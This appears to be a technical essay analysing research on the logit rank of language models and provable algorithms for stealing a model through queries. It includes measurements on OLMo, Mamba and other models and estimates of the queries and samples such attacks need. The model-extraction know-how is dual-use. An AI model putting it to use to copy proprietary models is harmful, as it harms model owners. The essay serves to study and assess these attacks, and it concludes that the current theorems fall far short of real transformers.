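One row of the logit matrix contains everything needed to generate text after its prefix. We apply softmax to the block for the empty continuation, sample a token, move to the block for that token, and repeat. A row of the probability matrix holds the same information, but averaging two of its rows mixes the distributions, while averaging two rows of logits takes the geometric mean of their next-token probabilities and rescales it. As a result, disjoint continuations, which force up the rank of the probability matrix, need not raise the rank of the logit matrix much.

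### The equivalent linear network

By the theorem in the previous section, a model has logit rank at most d exactly when an input-switched affine network with d hidden entries can generate it. We write x for the network's hidden vector, B for the matrix that turns x into logits, and A for the matrix that updates x after each token. Golowich and colleagues prove the two directions of this equivalence separately.

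One direction has a short proof. Let x be the hidden vector after prefix h, and let A₁ and A₂ be the matrices for the tokens of a two-token continuation. The logits after the continuation are BA₂A₁x, and BA₂A₁ doesn't depend on the prefix. The extended matrix is therefore the product of a matrix of hidden vectors, with d numbers per prefix, and a matrix that depends only on the continuations, so its rank can't exceed d. The argument would fail with plain log-probabilities instead of centred logits, because the constant that softmax subtracts is not a linear function of x.

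For the other direction, we choose d prefixes of each length whose rows span the rows of all other prefixes of that length. The hidden vector holds the coefficients that combine these spanning rows into the current text's row. When the model draws z, the row for the longer text consists of the old row's columns whose continuations begin with z. The same coefficients therefore build the new row from the rows of the spanning prefixes with z appended. Each of those rows is a known combination of the spanning rows for the next length, and substituting these combinations gives the new coefficients.

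Liu and Moitra's copy updates its coefficients in nearly the same way, but with an extra factor from Bayes' rule, Pr(o | h)/Pr(o | x). The factor disappears here because every logit is already conditional on all the text before it, so the update is linear.

In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed the version with the same matrices at every position, as an interpretable recurrent network. It wrote fairly coherent text at small scale but was far from the state of the art. Letting the matrices change with position adds little power, since a network with fixed matrices can imitate a changing one with T times as many hidden entries.

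### Copying with n + 1 numbers

A model that outputs n random bits and then repeats them has a probability matrix of rank 2ⁿ. Golowich and colleagues show that a linear network with n + 1 hidden entries can approximate this model to any accuracy.

The hidden vector starts as n zeros followed by a 1, and the last entry never changes. For the first n steps the output matrix is zero, so each bit is a fair coin flip. If the j-th bit is 1, the network adds the last entry to the j-th entry, changing it from 0 to 1. Otherwise the vector stays the same.

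For the next n steps the hidden vector stays fixed. To repeat bit j, the network gives token 0 a logit of C/2 and token 1 a logit of C times the vector's j-th entry, for some large constant C. That entry equals the stored bit, so the correct token's logit is C/2 higher whether the bit is 0 or 1, and the chance of a wrong bit is 1/(1 + e^(C/2)). With C = 40 and n = 20, the chance of any mistake across all 20 bits is about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

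Copying therefore rules out low rank for the probability matrix, whose rank is 1,048,576, but not for the logit matrix, which needs only 21 numbers per prefix. The parity table from the previous section is still not low rank, because its logit rank is 2ⁿ. A small linear network can count the positions where two strings both have a 1, since a count is a sum. But to make the sign of a logit depend on whether that count is even, the network would have to multiply many stored bits together, which a linear update can't do.

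### Building the matrix for a real model

Golowich and colleagues tested four transformers (OLMo 1B and 7B, Llama 1B and Gemma 1B) and Mamba 1.4B, a state-space model, which processes text through a recurrent state instead of attention. They also tested OLMo 1B with its initial random weights. The texts came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web pages. The procedure was:

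1. Draw up to 10,000 documents for prefixes and as many others for continuations.
2. From each document, take a random stretch of 200 characters and cut it at a random point between the 50th and the 200th, rounding to a whole word. Keep the part before the cut as a prefix, or the part after it as a continuation. Prefixes therefore have 50 to 200 characters and continuations at most 150. Measuring in characters allows every model to receive the same texts.
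3. Join every prefix to every continuation and run the model on the result. With 10,000 of each, this makes 100 million texts.
4. For each continuation, keep the logits of only 50 tokens, those that the model finds most likely after the continuation alone. This leaves about five billion entries instead of ten trillion.
5. Compute the singular values and fit a power law to them, in which the i-th value is C × i^(−α).
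6. Cut the singular value decomposition off at ranks from 5 to 500, turn the approximate logits back into probabilities, and measure the KL divergence from the model's own.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on smaller matrices, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 times fewer entries, to see whether the results depend on size.

Since the prefix and the continuation come from different documents, nearly all of the joined texts are incoherent. This is appropriate, because stealing algorithms also join prefixes to continuations that don't belong to them. The way step 4 selects tokens is more doubtful. If a prefix introduces a rare name and the next token is likely to repeat it, the continuation alone gives no hint of the name, so it probably won't be among the 50 selected tokens. The matrix may therefore omit some of the cases in which the prefix matters most.

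### Why one half is the threshold

The exponent α describes how quickly the singular values shrink. For α = 0.536, the fitted value for OLMo 7B, the law makes the 100th singular value about 8% of the first and the 1,000th about 2.5%. The squared error of a rank-r approximation can still be large, because it is the sum of the squares of all the singular values after the r-th, and there may be an enormous number of them.

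The squares shrink as i^(−2α). If α is above 1/2, their sum stays bounded as the matrix grows, so the terms after the r-th add up to little once r is large. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and any fixed number of terms becomes a negligible share of it.

With α = 0.374, the value for the untrained model, reducing the Frobenius error to half the norm of the matrix requires about 32% of the full rank, whether the matrix has a million rows or 10⁵⁰. With α = 0.536, a rank of about 130 million achieves the same error for a matrix of any size. The threshold therefore separates models whose required rank grows with the number of possible texts, and so exponentially with the length of the texts, from models whose required rank stops growing.

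The required rank can stop growing and still be enormous, though. Golowich and colleagues prove that for α above 1/2 the relative error at rank r is at most a constant times r^(1/2 − α). For OLMo 7B the exponent is −0.036, so halving this bound takes 2^(1/0.036), or about 230 million, times the rank. Under a pure power law, reducing the relative error to 0.1 in a matrix of unlimited size would take a rank of about 3 × 10²⁷.

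### The measured exponents

The last column below applies the same formula to every exponent that Golowich and colleagues report.

| Model | Texts | Prefixes | Exponent α | Increase in rank that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.536 | 230 million times |
| OLMo 1B | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.561 | 86,000 times |
| Mamba 1.4B | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.563 | 60,000 times |
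| Gemma 1B | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.565 | 43,000 times |
| Llama 1B | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.573 | 13,000 times |
| OLMo 1B | Web pages | 4,000 | 0.539 | 52 million times |
| OLMo 1B | Computer code | 4,000 | 0.589 | 2,400 times |
| OLMo 1B | Mathematics | 4,000 | 0.590 | 2,200 times |
| OLMo 1B | Scientific papers | 4,000 | 0.598 | 1,200 times |
| OLMo 1B, 200 likeliest tokens | Wikipedia | 2,000 | 0.543 | 10 million times |
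| OLMo 1B, 50 random tokens | Wikipedia | 4,000 | 0.527 | 140 billion times |
| OLMo 1B, untrained | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.374 | no fixed factor |

All the trained models are above 1/2, and the untrained one is well below it. The agreement among five models from four families, one of them not a transformer, is good evidence that training produces this structure and that it isn't a quirk of one network. The structure is also far from random. If the entries were independent random numbers, the largest singular value of a matrix this size would be only about a third larger than the smallest, and a rank-500 approximation would leave a relative error of at least 0.97.

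But the margin above 1/2 is small, and the last column depends only on this margin. Lowering the exponent from 0.598 to 0.527 raises the factor from 1,200 to 140 billion, so small errors in the fit matter a great deal. The fit is a least-squares regression on the logarithms of the singular values. It leaves out the largest one, weights the i-th value by 1/i, and includes a second term for the sharp drop near full rank. These choices are reasonable, but different ones could move the exponent by a few hundredths, which is about as large as the margin.

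The exponent also falls slightly as the matrix grows. Golowich and colleagues suggest that the first few singular values form a slight hump, whose effect fades in larger matrices. This effect does not explain why the two variants with other choices of tokens have lower exponents than the main experiment on OLMo 1B, although the paper suggests it might. The variants used smaller matrices, with about 2,000 and 4,000 prefixes instead of 10,000, so by this trend their exponents should have been higher.

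The choice of tokens is a more likely cause. Keeping the 50 most likely tokens gave 0.561, keeping the 200 most likely gave 0.543, and keeping 50 random tokens gave 0.527. The last number may be the most relevant in the table for testing the definition of logit rank, because that definition covers the whole vocabulary, and most tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 are unlikely.

### What a finite matrix hides

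Even if the exponent is exactly right, a sample of 10,000 prefixes makes low-rank approximation look better than it would be for the whole matrix. The sample has at most 10,000 singular values, so the long tail beyond them doesn't count as error. We can calculate the size of this effect for a matrix whose singular values are exactly i^(−0.536):

| Rank of the approximation | Relative error, 10,000 rows | Relative error, 1 million rows | Relative error, unlimited rows |
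|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

At rank 5,000, the error in the unlimited matrix is more than three times the error in the sample. But the exponent would be the same in all three columns, which is why it is reported and checked for stability.

These figures assume that the largest singular value also follows the law. The fit excludes this value, and it may well be larger than the law predicts, plausibly because it mostly captures what all prefixes have in common, which is the prediction the model would make from the continuation alone. If so, the true relative errors are smaller than those in the table, but only because the norm includes a large part that doesn't depend on the prefix. The error would be larger relative to the rest of the matrix, which is the part a thief would struggle to get right.

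### The error in probabilities

The Frobenius error weights all logits equally, whereas the average KL divergence gives most of the weight to plausible tokens. Golowich and colleagues prove that for any two vectors of logits, the KL divergence between their softmax distributions is at most half the squared Euclidean distance between them. The proof writes the divergence as the gap between ln(Σ exp(vᵢ)) and its tangent, then uses the fact that this function never curves more steeply than ½‖v‖². The squared Frobenius error shrinks at least as fast as r^(−0.072) for OLMo 7B, so the bound on the KL divergence does too. At that rate, halving the bound could take about 15,000 times the rank.

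The measured divergence falls much faster. For OLMo 7B, it lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.6 nats over ranks from 5 to 500. If it fell from 0.6 to 0.1 nats over those ranks, it would halve on average with each sixfold increase in rank. A baseline that predicts from the continuation alone, without the prefix, appears at the top of the same plot.

The gap between the bound and the measurement has two causes. The first is that the bound covers the worst case for where the errors fall. If a single logit is wrong by 1 and its token has probability 0.001, the bound allows a divergence of 0.5, but the actual divergence is about 0.0007. Errors in the logits of unlikely tokens therefore increase the Frobenius error but barely affect the predictions.

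The other reason is that the measured matrix is finite. Under the pure power law, the squared error falls by two-thirds between rank 5 and rank 500 in a matrix of 10,000 rows, but by only 28% in an infinite matrix. Some of the measured improvement could therefore disappear at larger sizes. However, Golowich and colleagues found a similar power law for the divergence in matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries.

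The divergence also covers only the 50 selected tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, so it would not increase if the approximation gave far too much probability to some other token. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity about 10% higher, which would be a respectable result for a small student model. However, this is a per-token average, while the stealing theorems guarantee closeness over whole texts.

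### The change during training

Golowich and colleagues also examined when the low-rank structure appears during training. They used checkpoints of OLMo 1B, which are copies of the model saved during training, and measured the KL error of low-rank approximations with about 4,000 prefixes and continuations. The checkpoints ranged from the untrained model to one trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, and the finished model was also included. The error dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly towards its final value.

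The early drop makes sense. A model that has learned only which words tend to follow each other predicts from the last few tokens, so the prefix hardly affects its predictions after a long continuation. The rows of its matrix are then nearly identical, and a matrix of very low rank approximates them well. As the model learns to use more distant text, the rows become less similar.

On this reading, the slow rise afterwards matters more for model stealing, because it suggests that better models are harder to approximate. The exponents for the OLMo family are consistent with this, at 0.536 for the 7B model and 0.561 for the 1B model on the same texts. Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but we can't assume that a much stronger model's exponent is above 1/2 without measuring it.

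### Predicting a target from other prefixes

A good fit to a matrix could be a coincidence of the particular prefixes and continuations in it. If the structure is real, the coefficients that relate prefixes to each other should also work for continuations that were not used to find them.

Golowich and colleagues first tested this by shuffling all the tokens among their continuations, which turned the continuations into nonsense. They built low-rank approximations from the real and the nonsense continuations for the same 10,000 prefixes, at ranks from 10 to 322. The column spaces of the two approximations overlapped far more than random spaces of the same dimension would. Approximations from different models also overlapped, except when one model was untrained. So the linear relations seem to belong largely to the prefixes themselves.

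A stricter test uses the relations to write text. The procedure, which they call LinGen, works as follows:

1. Choose a target prefix, 40,000 other prefixes of 8 to 30 tokens, and 10,000 continuations, all from Wikipedia.
2. Use linear regression to find coefficients that build the target's row from the 40,000 other rows.
3. To write each token, run the model on every one of the 40,000 prefixes followed by the text written so far. Combine the resulting logits using the coefficients, apply softmax and draw a token.
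4. Compare the combined distribution with the model's own distribution after the target and the same text.

The experiment used OLMo 1B to write five 15-token texts for each of 50 targets and summed the KL divergence over the 15 positions. A harder version shuffled the tokens of the 40,000 prefixes and of the continuations, so the target's predictions had to be derived from gibberish.

| Method | Total KL divergence, Wikipedia prefixes | Total KL divergence, shuffled prefixes |
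|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| The same with coefficients from next-token logits only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| The model itself, seeing only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| An earlier checkpoint of the model, after 4 trillion tokens | 6.46 | 6.55 |

The comparison with next-token logits distinguishes low rank over sequences from the softmax bottleneck. Coefficients fitted only to the next token work well at the first position, but the generated text then drifts off topic. For example, after a prompt about an Indian singer's devotional songs, the text moved on to a conversation between "Rebecca and Mr. Costa". Coefficients fitted over many continuations kept the text on its subject, a result the bottleneck alone could not have produced.

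The most striking result is that LinGen beats the earlier checkpoint, a fully capable model that has seen the target prefix directly. The five-token baseline shows that the prefix carries information missing from the text so far, and LinGen recovers most of it.

This is evidence that linear relations between prefixes exist and carry over to new text. It is weaker evidence about rank, because the regression may use all 40,000 rows. LinGen also isn't a copy of the model. Finding the coefficients requires querying the model on the target prefix followed by each of the 10,000 continuations, and the procedure queries the original model 40,000 times for each token it writes. A linear network would have to update its own hidden vector, and errors in one update would affect the next.

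A lemma in the same paper shows that a small regression error for LinGen implies a small divergence on real text, provided the continuations used for the regression vary enough in every direction in which real continuations vary. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is too loose to apply to their experiments, so the measured totals are the main support for the claim. Even a total of 2.85 nats over 15 tokens is compatible with a total variation distance close to 1.

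### How far the measurements reach

The models tested have between one and seven billion parameters, and no joined text is longer than 350 characters, or roughly 80 tokens. Commercial models are far larger and accept texts thousands of times longer. Short Wikipedia snippets also give a model little chance to do the things that make long prompts useful, such as applying a rule from the prompt to new data.

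Suppose, as in the parity table, that a prefix gives a string of 40 bits, and a continuation gives another and asks whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is even. A model that always gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one would reproduce the signs of a Walsh–Hadamard matrix with 2⁴⁰ rows. By a theorem of Jürgen Forster, any matrix with those signs has a rank of at least 2²⁰, or about a million. The logit rank in the strict sense, over all prefixes, would then be over a million, even if a low-rank matrix fit well on average over ordinary text, where such questions are rare.

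Extrapolation is the larger problem. The experiment covers matrix sizes from 2,500 to 10,000, but the definition covers all texts. Even if only 20 tokens were plausible at each position, there would be about 10⁵² plausible prefixes of 40 tokens. The power law may continue beyond the measured range, but if OLMo 7B's exponent fell by 0.04 between 10⁴ and 10⁵² rows, it would be below 1/2, and the required rank would then grow in proportion to the size of the matrix. This is a real possibility, since the exponent already declines slightly within the measured range.

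As of December 2026, only the same three researchers appear to have repeated the measurement. In their December 2025 paper, Golowich and colleagues used 4,000 prefixes and continuations of 1 to 20 tokens that OLMo 2 1B had generated, and found that the average absolute error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1.

The nearest independent work, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), compares transformers' predictions with the distributions of next tokens observed after given contexts in training data. A logit matrix of rank 2,560, the hidden dimension of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, fitted those distributions far better than even the largest trained transformers did. This counts against Yang and colleagues' suspicion that the softmax bottleneck is too tight for natural language. But the result covers only the next token, and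 here too it is unknown whether the low-rank fit would hold for a larger sample.

A useful replication would measure the exponent α of one model on matrices of 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 prefixes, with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The tester can find the singular values without a full decomposition by multiplying the matrix by its own transpose and taking the square roots of the product's eigenvalues. The product is a square table with one row per prefix, and the tester can build it up one continuation at a time. If α levelled off above 1/2, the case for extrapolating would be much stronger. Repeating the measurement on a larger model, with prompts of several thousand tokens, would show whether the decline from OLMo 1B to OLMo 7B continues.

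## Comparing the measured error with what the proofs tolerate

A stealing theorem applies to a real transformer only if its proof tolerates the distance between the transformer and the nearest low-rank model. For each proof, we can calculate the largest distance it tolerates and compare that with the measurements.

### The slack in the probability theorem

Liu and Moitra state their theorem for models of exact rank S, but their proof needs only that some rank-S distribution is close to the learner's noisy estimate of the model. After every prefix, the next-token distributions of the two must be within a small distance ε of each other.

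The same argument covers a transformer that is only approximately rank S. Suppose its next-token distributions lie within ε/2 of a rank-S model's after every prefix. With enough samples, the learner's estimates lie within ε/2 of the transformer's distributions, and so within ε of the rank-S model's. Liu and Moitra do not state this version, but it is a short inference from their proof.

They require ε to be smaller than one over some large polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length T and 1/η, where η is the target error for whole texts. They don't specify the polynomial, but the exponents in the proof put a ceiling on ε:

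1. The copy's sampling step needs a working accuracy of (0.1η/T)¹⁰. Call this number a.
2. The spanner may fail to represent at most a share a of typical prefixes. The proof bounds that share by γ^0.1, where γ is the spanner's own error, so γ can't exceed a¹⁰.
3. To find the spanner, the learner needs rows that lie within γ of an S-dimensional space. The proof allows a next-token error of ε to push the rows off that space by ε^0.1, so ε can't exceed γ¹⁰.

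Together, these steps give ε ≤ (0.1η/T)¹⁰⁰⁰. For texts of 20 tokens and a target error of 0.5, that is about 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰.

Liu and Moitra had no reason to keep the exponents small, since any polynomial proves their theorem, and a careful rewrite would surely relax this requirement by an enormous factor. The main obstacle is that the error at a single token can be large, whatever the exponents. For the shop's chatbot that starts its reply with the customer's eight-digit order number, any model of rank up to a million has an average total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the chatbot's rows for those prompts. The distance over eight tokens is at most eight times the largest distance at a single token, so, with one token per digit, at least one next-token distribution must differ by 0.12 or more. No proof could treat that as small, because errors of 0.12 per token can add up to more than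 1 within nine tokens.

### Why typical text is not enough

Closeness after every prefix is a strong requirement, and a learner that only reads samples wouldn't need it. Suppose such a learner reads 1,000 texts from a source within total variation distance 0.00001 of a low-rank model. Its chance of success is at most 1 percentage point lower than if the texts came from the low-rank model itself.

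A learner that chooses its own prefixes loses this protection, as Golowich and colleagues explain in their December 2025 paper. At each cut, Liu and Moitra's learner appends every token in the vocabulary to its spanning prefixes, then selects the next spanner from these extended prefixes and freshly sampled ones. A spanner tends to include rows that differ from the rest, and an odd token is likely to produce such a row. A prefix with an odd token can therefore be selected, extended with another odd token at the next cut, and selected again.

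If the learner picks each token of a text with twice the probability that the model gives it, it queries a 20-token text about a million times more often than the model writes it, and a 100-token text about 10³⁰ times more often. The model described earlier behaves like a small hidden Markov model except in the one text in a million that begins with a special token. A learner of this kind could spend much of its time on those exceptions. Nobody has shown that this happens with a real transformer, but the proof can't rule it out, so it can't rely on closeness over typical text.

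### An average over spliced texts

The logit theorems start from a more realistic assumption. Golowich and colleagues' October 2025 paper gives an efficient algorithm that learns any model of exactly low logit rank from logit queries. Real transformers have only approximately low logit rank, and the December paper extends the result to them.

Its definition of approximate logit rank averages the error over spliced texts. Here is how to make one, with the cut after the fourth token and the prediction at the eighth:

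1. Sample two texts from the model, say "The train to Leeds leaves at noon" and "Whisk the eggs until pale and thick".
2. Keep the first three tokens of the first text and add a uniformly random token: "The train to purple".
3. Add the fifth to seventh tokens of the second text: "The train to purple pale and thick".
4. Choose another random token, say "harbour", and look up its logit after the spliced text.

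ε-approximate logit rank d means that a rank-d matrix predicts such logits with average error at most ε. The definition has to include the random tokens because the learner tries every token of the vocabulary in both places.

The full theorem also requires the low-rank matrix to be a product of two matrices with bounded rows and columns. This requirement is mild because the resources the algorithm needs grow only with the logarithm of the bound, and for a matrix with entries of moderate size that logarithm is roughly proportional to the length of the text.

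### How the learner avoids strange prefixes

The learner in the December paper, like Liu and Moitra's, stores a spanner for each cut and compares rows on a manageable list of continuations. A random sample of continuations is good enough with probabilities but not with logits.

Suppose the logits for tokens a and b are (40, 0) after one prefix and (40, 20) after another. A million samples after either prefix will almost certainly all be a, so they won't show the difference in b's logit. But the copy combines rows with arbitrary coefficients, which can make that difference matter. If it multiplies both rows by 1/40, it gets (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the probability of token a is 0.73 for the first and 0.62 for the second. The learner can't determine in advance which combinations the copy will need, and it can't try them all.

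Golowich and colleagues therefore let the learner discover the important continuations by making mistakes:

1. Start with one continuation for each cut, taken from a sampled text.
2. Sample many prefixes, query their logits on the listed continuations, and choose a spanner for each cut. Its coefficients lie between −2 and 2.
3. Sample fresh texts from the model. At each position, compute the coefficients that the copy would use if it had written the text so far.
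4. Check that the coefficients before and after each token agree about the logits further along the same text, for every possible next token.
5. If they disagree by more than a threshold somewhere, add the offending continuation to the list and return to step 2. If every check passes, stop.

Low logit rank guarantees that the restarts end. In a model of logit rank d, each prefix corresponds to a vector of d numbers and each continuation to another, and the logit is their inner product. When a check fails, the two sets of coefficients describe vectors whose difference is perpendicular to the vector of every continuation on the list but not to the new one's. The new vector therefore can't be a linear combination of the old ones, which can happen at most d times in a d-dimensional space. Errors in the logits raise this number by a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, the learner restarts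 roughly 500 × 20 = 10,000 times for rank 500 and 20 tokens.

The copy also has to keep its coefficients small. If it multiplied by a stored table at each token, as the linear network does, then with 1,000 coefficients, their size could grow a thousandfold per token, and errors would grow with them. Liu and Moitra prevent this by projecting in KL divergence, but that is no longer a convex problem here. Instead, at every token, the copy solves a linear program that chooses the coefficients for all the cuts so far at once. The program keeps every coefficient between −2 and 2 and makes neighbouring cuts agree on all the listed continuations. A solution exists for nearly all typical texts because the spanners represent those texts well.

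The first cut starts from the true row, and each link to the next cut adds an error of at most the threshold from step 4. After t tokens, the average logit error is at most about t times the threshold, and the error over a whole text of T tokens is at most about T² times the threshold.

An average error is enough because of the form of the queries. The learner takes its spanning prefixes only from sampled texts and never extends them repeatedly from one cut to the next. Every query joins the opening of one sampled text, at most one arbitrary token, and a stretch of another sampled text. These are the spliced texts in the definition, so the learner can't drift into regions that the model almost never visits.

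### From an average to every query

The core of the proof requires the logits to lie within a small distance of a low-rank matrix at every query the learner makes, not just on average. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this distance can be at most η/(T³ × d^1.5). For texts of T = 20 tokens, rank d = 500 and a target error of η = 0.5, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

Golowich and colleagues use Markov's inequality to go from the average error to the error on every query. For example, at most one in a thousand queries can have an error more than a thousand times the average. The theorem has to cover every combination of two sampled texts, two positions and two arbitrary tokens. The proof limits the number of sampled texts to the number of queries, about 8 × 10³³ for a vocabulary of 100,000. That makes about 3 × 10⁸⁰ combinations, so the average error has to be about 3 × 10⁸⁰ times smaller than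 6 × 10⁻⁹.

For a vocabulary of O tokens, the final condition is

η⁹ ≥ T³¹ × d^9.5 × O⁴ × ε,

again without constants and logarithms. Each factor reduces the average error ε that the theorem tolerates:

| Quantity | Value | Factor in the formula | Size of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | 20 | T³¹ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Rank | 500 | d^9.5 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Vocabulary | 100,000 | O⁴ | 10²⁰ |
| Target error | 0.5 | 1/η⁹ | 512 |

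The product is about 5 × 10⁸⁸, so the average logit error must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁹. A target of 0.5 is generous because it lets the copy's distribution over whole texts differ from the model's by half the maximum.

Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is too imprecise to meet this condition. It keeps about 16 significant digits, so a logit of 10 carries an error of around 10⁻¹⁵. Rounding alone would make a network of exactly low logit rank miss the condition by more than 70 orders of magnitude. Even for a toy model with two possible tokens, texts of ten tokens and rank 2, the theorem tolerates an average error of only about 2 × 10⁻³⁸.

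Some of this comes from loose counting. By the paper's count, the learner draws only about 8 × 10²⁴ sampled texts, and using that number in place of the number of queries would relax the requirement to about 10⁻⁷¹. However, the theorem's statement has the fourth power of the vocabulary size in the number of queries, while the calculation in the proof has only the first power. If the fourth power were right, the same argument would require an error near 10⁻¹¹⁹. The exact figure therefore means little, but every version is far smaller than any measurable error.

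### The measured error

Golowich and colleagues measured the average absolute error on OLMo 2 1B at ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so the hundredfold increase in rank removed only about 37% of it.

The next table compares this decline with the theorem's requirement, using the same example of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a target error of 0.5.

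| Rank | Average error the theorem tolerates | Measured error, relative to rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1 |
| 50 | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.79 |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.63 |

Suppose the error at rank 500 were only a hundredth of a logit. It would still be about 5 × 10⁸⁶ times too large.

Raising the rank increases the ratio of measured error to tolerated error. Each tenfold increase in rank cuts the measured error by a fifth but the tolerated error by a factor of three billion. The theorem is therefore closest to covering the model at rank 1, where it tolerates an error of about 10⁻⁶³.

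Golowich and colleagues say their assumption matches what they observe in practice, except for the exponent. For the theorem to give a useful guarantee, the error at rank d must fall faster than d^−9.5, but they measure d^−0.1. They acknowledge this gap and present the theorem as a starting point, which is fair because the proof handles the right kind of error. The exponent, however, determines whether the theorem applies to a given transformer.

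A different approximation wouldn't change this comparison much. Truncating the singular value decomposition minimises the squared error, so another matrix of the same rank may have a smaller average absolute error. But that error would have to be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller to fall within what the proofs tolerate.

The error was also measured on only a small part of the full matrix. It was essentially the same in submatrices with half or a quarter as many entries, and Golowich and colleagues take this as a sign that it would stay low across the full matrix. But a quarter as many entries can mean half as many rows and columns, which is a short range for extrapolating to 10⁵⁰ rows. A larger matrix could only be harder to approximate, so this uncertainty doesn't make the theorem more likely to apply.

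### Could the rank drop out of the bound?

Raising the rank reduces the approximation error, but the factor d^9.5 in the theorem makes the tolerated error smaller still. Golowich and colleagues therefore ask, as their first open problem, whether some algorithm has a guarantee that does not depend on the rank, even if its running time grows with the rank. With such a guarantee, raising the rank would help.

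A classical result suggests that, in at least one special case, the error guarantee need not worsen as the number of terms in the approximation grows. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour studied a learner that can query an unknown function at any string of n bits. They considered functions that are within mean squared error ε of a weighted sum of d parities. A parity is +1 or −1 depending on whether a fixed subset of the bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Their algorithm finds an approximation whose error is at most a constant times ε, however large d is.

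We can restate this problem in terms of logits by building a language model that writes n random bits and then one more, whose logit is the function's value. If the function is exactly a sum of d parities, the model has logit rank d, because a linear network can track each parity in one hidden entry and flip that entry's sign whenever a bit in the parity's subset is 1. Applied to this model, Golowich and colleagues' theorem gives a weaker version of the Kushilevitz–Mansour result, in which powers of n and d multiply the error. The Kushilevitz–Mansour result shows that the rank factor is avoidable for this family of models, but its proof uses the structure of uniformly random bits, which ordinary text doesn't have.

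Removing the rank factor would not be enough by itself, because the other factors would still require an average error of about 10⁻⁶³. At the measured rate, reducing the error by 63 orders of magnitude would take 10⁶³⁰ times the rank, but the whole matrix for texts of 20 tokens never has a rank above 10⁵⁰.

Golowich and colleagues note that some polynomial dependence on the text length and the vocabulary size is unavoidable, so better exponents on them can help only up to a point. An example shows why for the vocabulary. A model writes uniformly random tokens until the last one, which it chooses from two candidates, A and B, according to an arbitrary table with one entry for every possible text. The chosen token gets a logit 14.5 above all the others, which gives it a probability of 0.95.

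A rank-1 matrix that always assigns 7.25 to both A and B, and zero to everything else, has the wrong value for only two logits out of 100,000, so its average error is 0.000145. But no learner can predict the table's entries for texts it hasn't queried, so its copy will stay at a total variation distance of about 0.48 from the model. Any theorem that uses this average to guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.4 must therefore require an average logit error below 0.000145.

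That is 84 orders of magnitude more lenient than the current requirement, but the error falls too slowly with rank to meet even this looser requirement. If the error at rank 500 were 0.1, reducing it to 0.000145 at the measured rate would take a rank of about 10³¹.

Unlike this example, real models probably don't concentrate their deviations on the two tokens that matter. A theorem could use that by assuming a small average KL divergence instead, which fell much faster with rank in the October paper. But its proof would have to deal with the queries that splice in implausible tokens, where a small average guarantees almost nothing.

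### A trial on children's stories

Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They learned a copy of rank 4,000 and printed two continuations of "Once upon a time". One is about a family who live in a big house, and in the other a baby bear is upset, "but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

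The output is recognisably a story, with mostly correct grammar. The theorem guarantees nothing at these sizes, so this result suggests that the algorithm's basic design tolerates far more error than the proof allows. Provable bounds are often this pessimistic, and a learner may work well on models that no theorem covers.

Two sentences are very weak evidence about stealing. Golowich and colleagues do not report the distance between the copy and the original for this run, or a comparison with a small network trained on the same number of queries. Children's stories that begin "Once upon a time" are also among the most predictable texts. The natural check is to sample a few thousand stories from the original model and compare the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. That would estimate the KL divergence over whole stories and show how quickly it grows with length.

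The copy may also be large. A rank-4,000 model written as a linear network needs an update matrix of 16 million numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and each matrix is twice the size of the original model.

### Samples in place of logits

Liu and Moitra's learner needs only sampled continuations, while the logit theorem's learner needs the logits of every possible next token, which commercial services generally withhold.

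Golowich and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds, up to constant factors, when the logits returned to the learner have errors as large as the approximation error ε. A learner that can only draw samples could therefore try to estimate the logits by querying the same prefix many times and counting how often each token appears.

Because of unlikely tokens, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the logits. If every centred logit lies between −λ and λ, the least likely token has a probability of at least e^(−2λ)/O. Estimating all the logits to within x then takes on the order of e^(2λ) × O × ln(O/δ)/x² samples, where δ is the allowed chance of failure.

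Some services let the user set a temperature, which divides all the logits before softmax. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens appear in samples more often. If the temperature equals λ, the scaled logits lie between −1 and 1 and the exponential factor shrinks to e². The learner must then estimate the scaled logits more accurately, because it multiplies them by the temperature afterwards, but this introduces only a polynomial factor.

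The table gives the approximate number of samples per prefix for a vocabulary of 100,000, logits between −10 and 10, an accuracy of 0.1 in the original logits and a 1% chance of failure.

| Temperature | Samples per prefix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 1 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 1 × 10¹¹ |

A service that caps the temperature at a low value therefore makes this attack much harder. Even the figure in the last row is infeasible, since it covers only a single prefix. The core of the theorem also requires logits accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.1, which multiplies the figure in every row by more than 10¹⁴.

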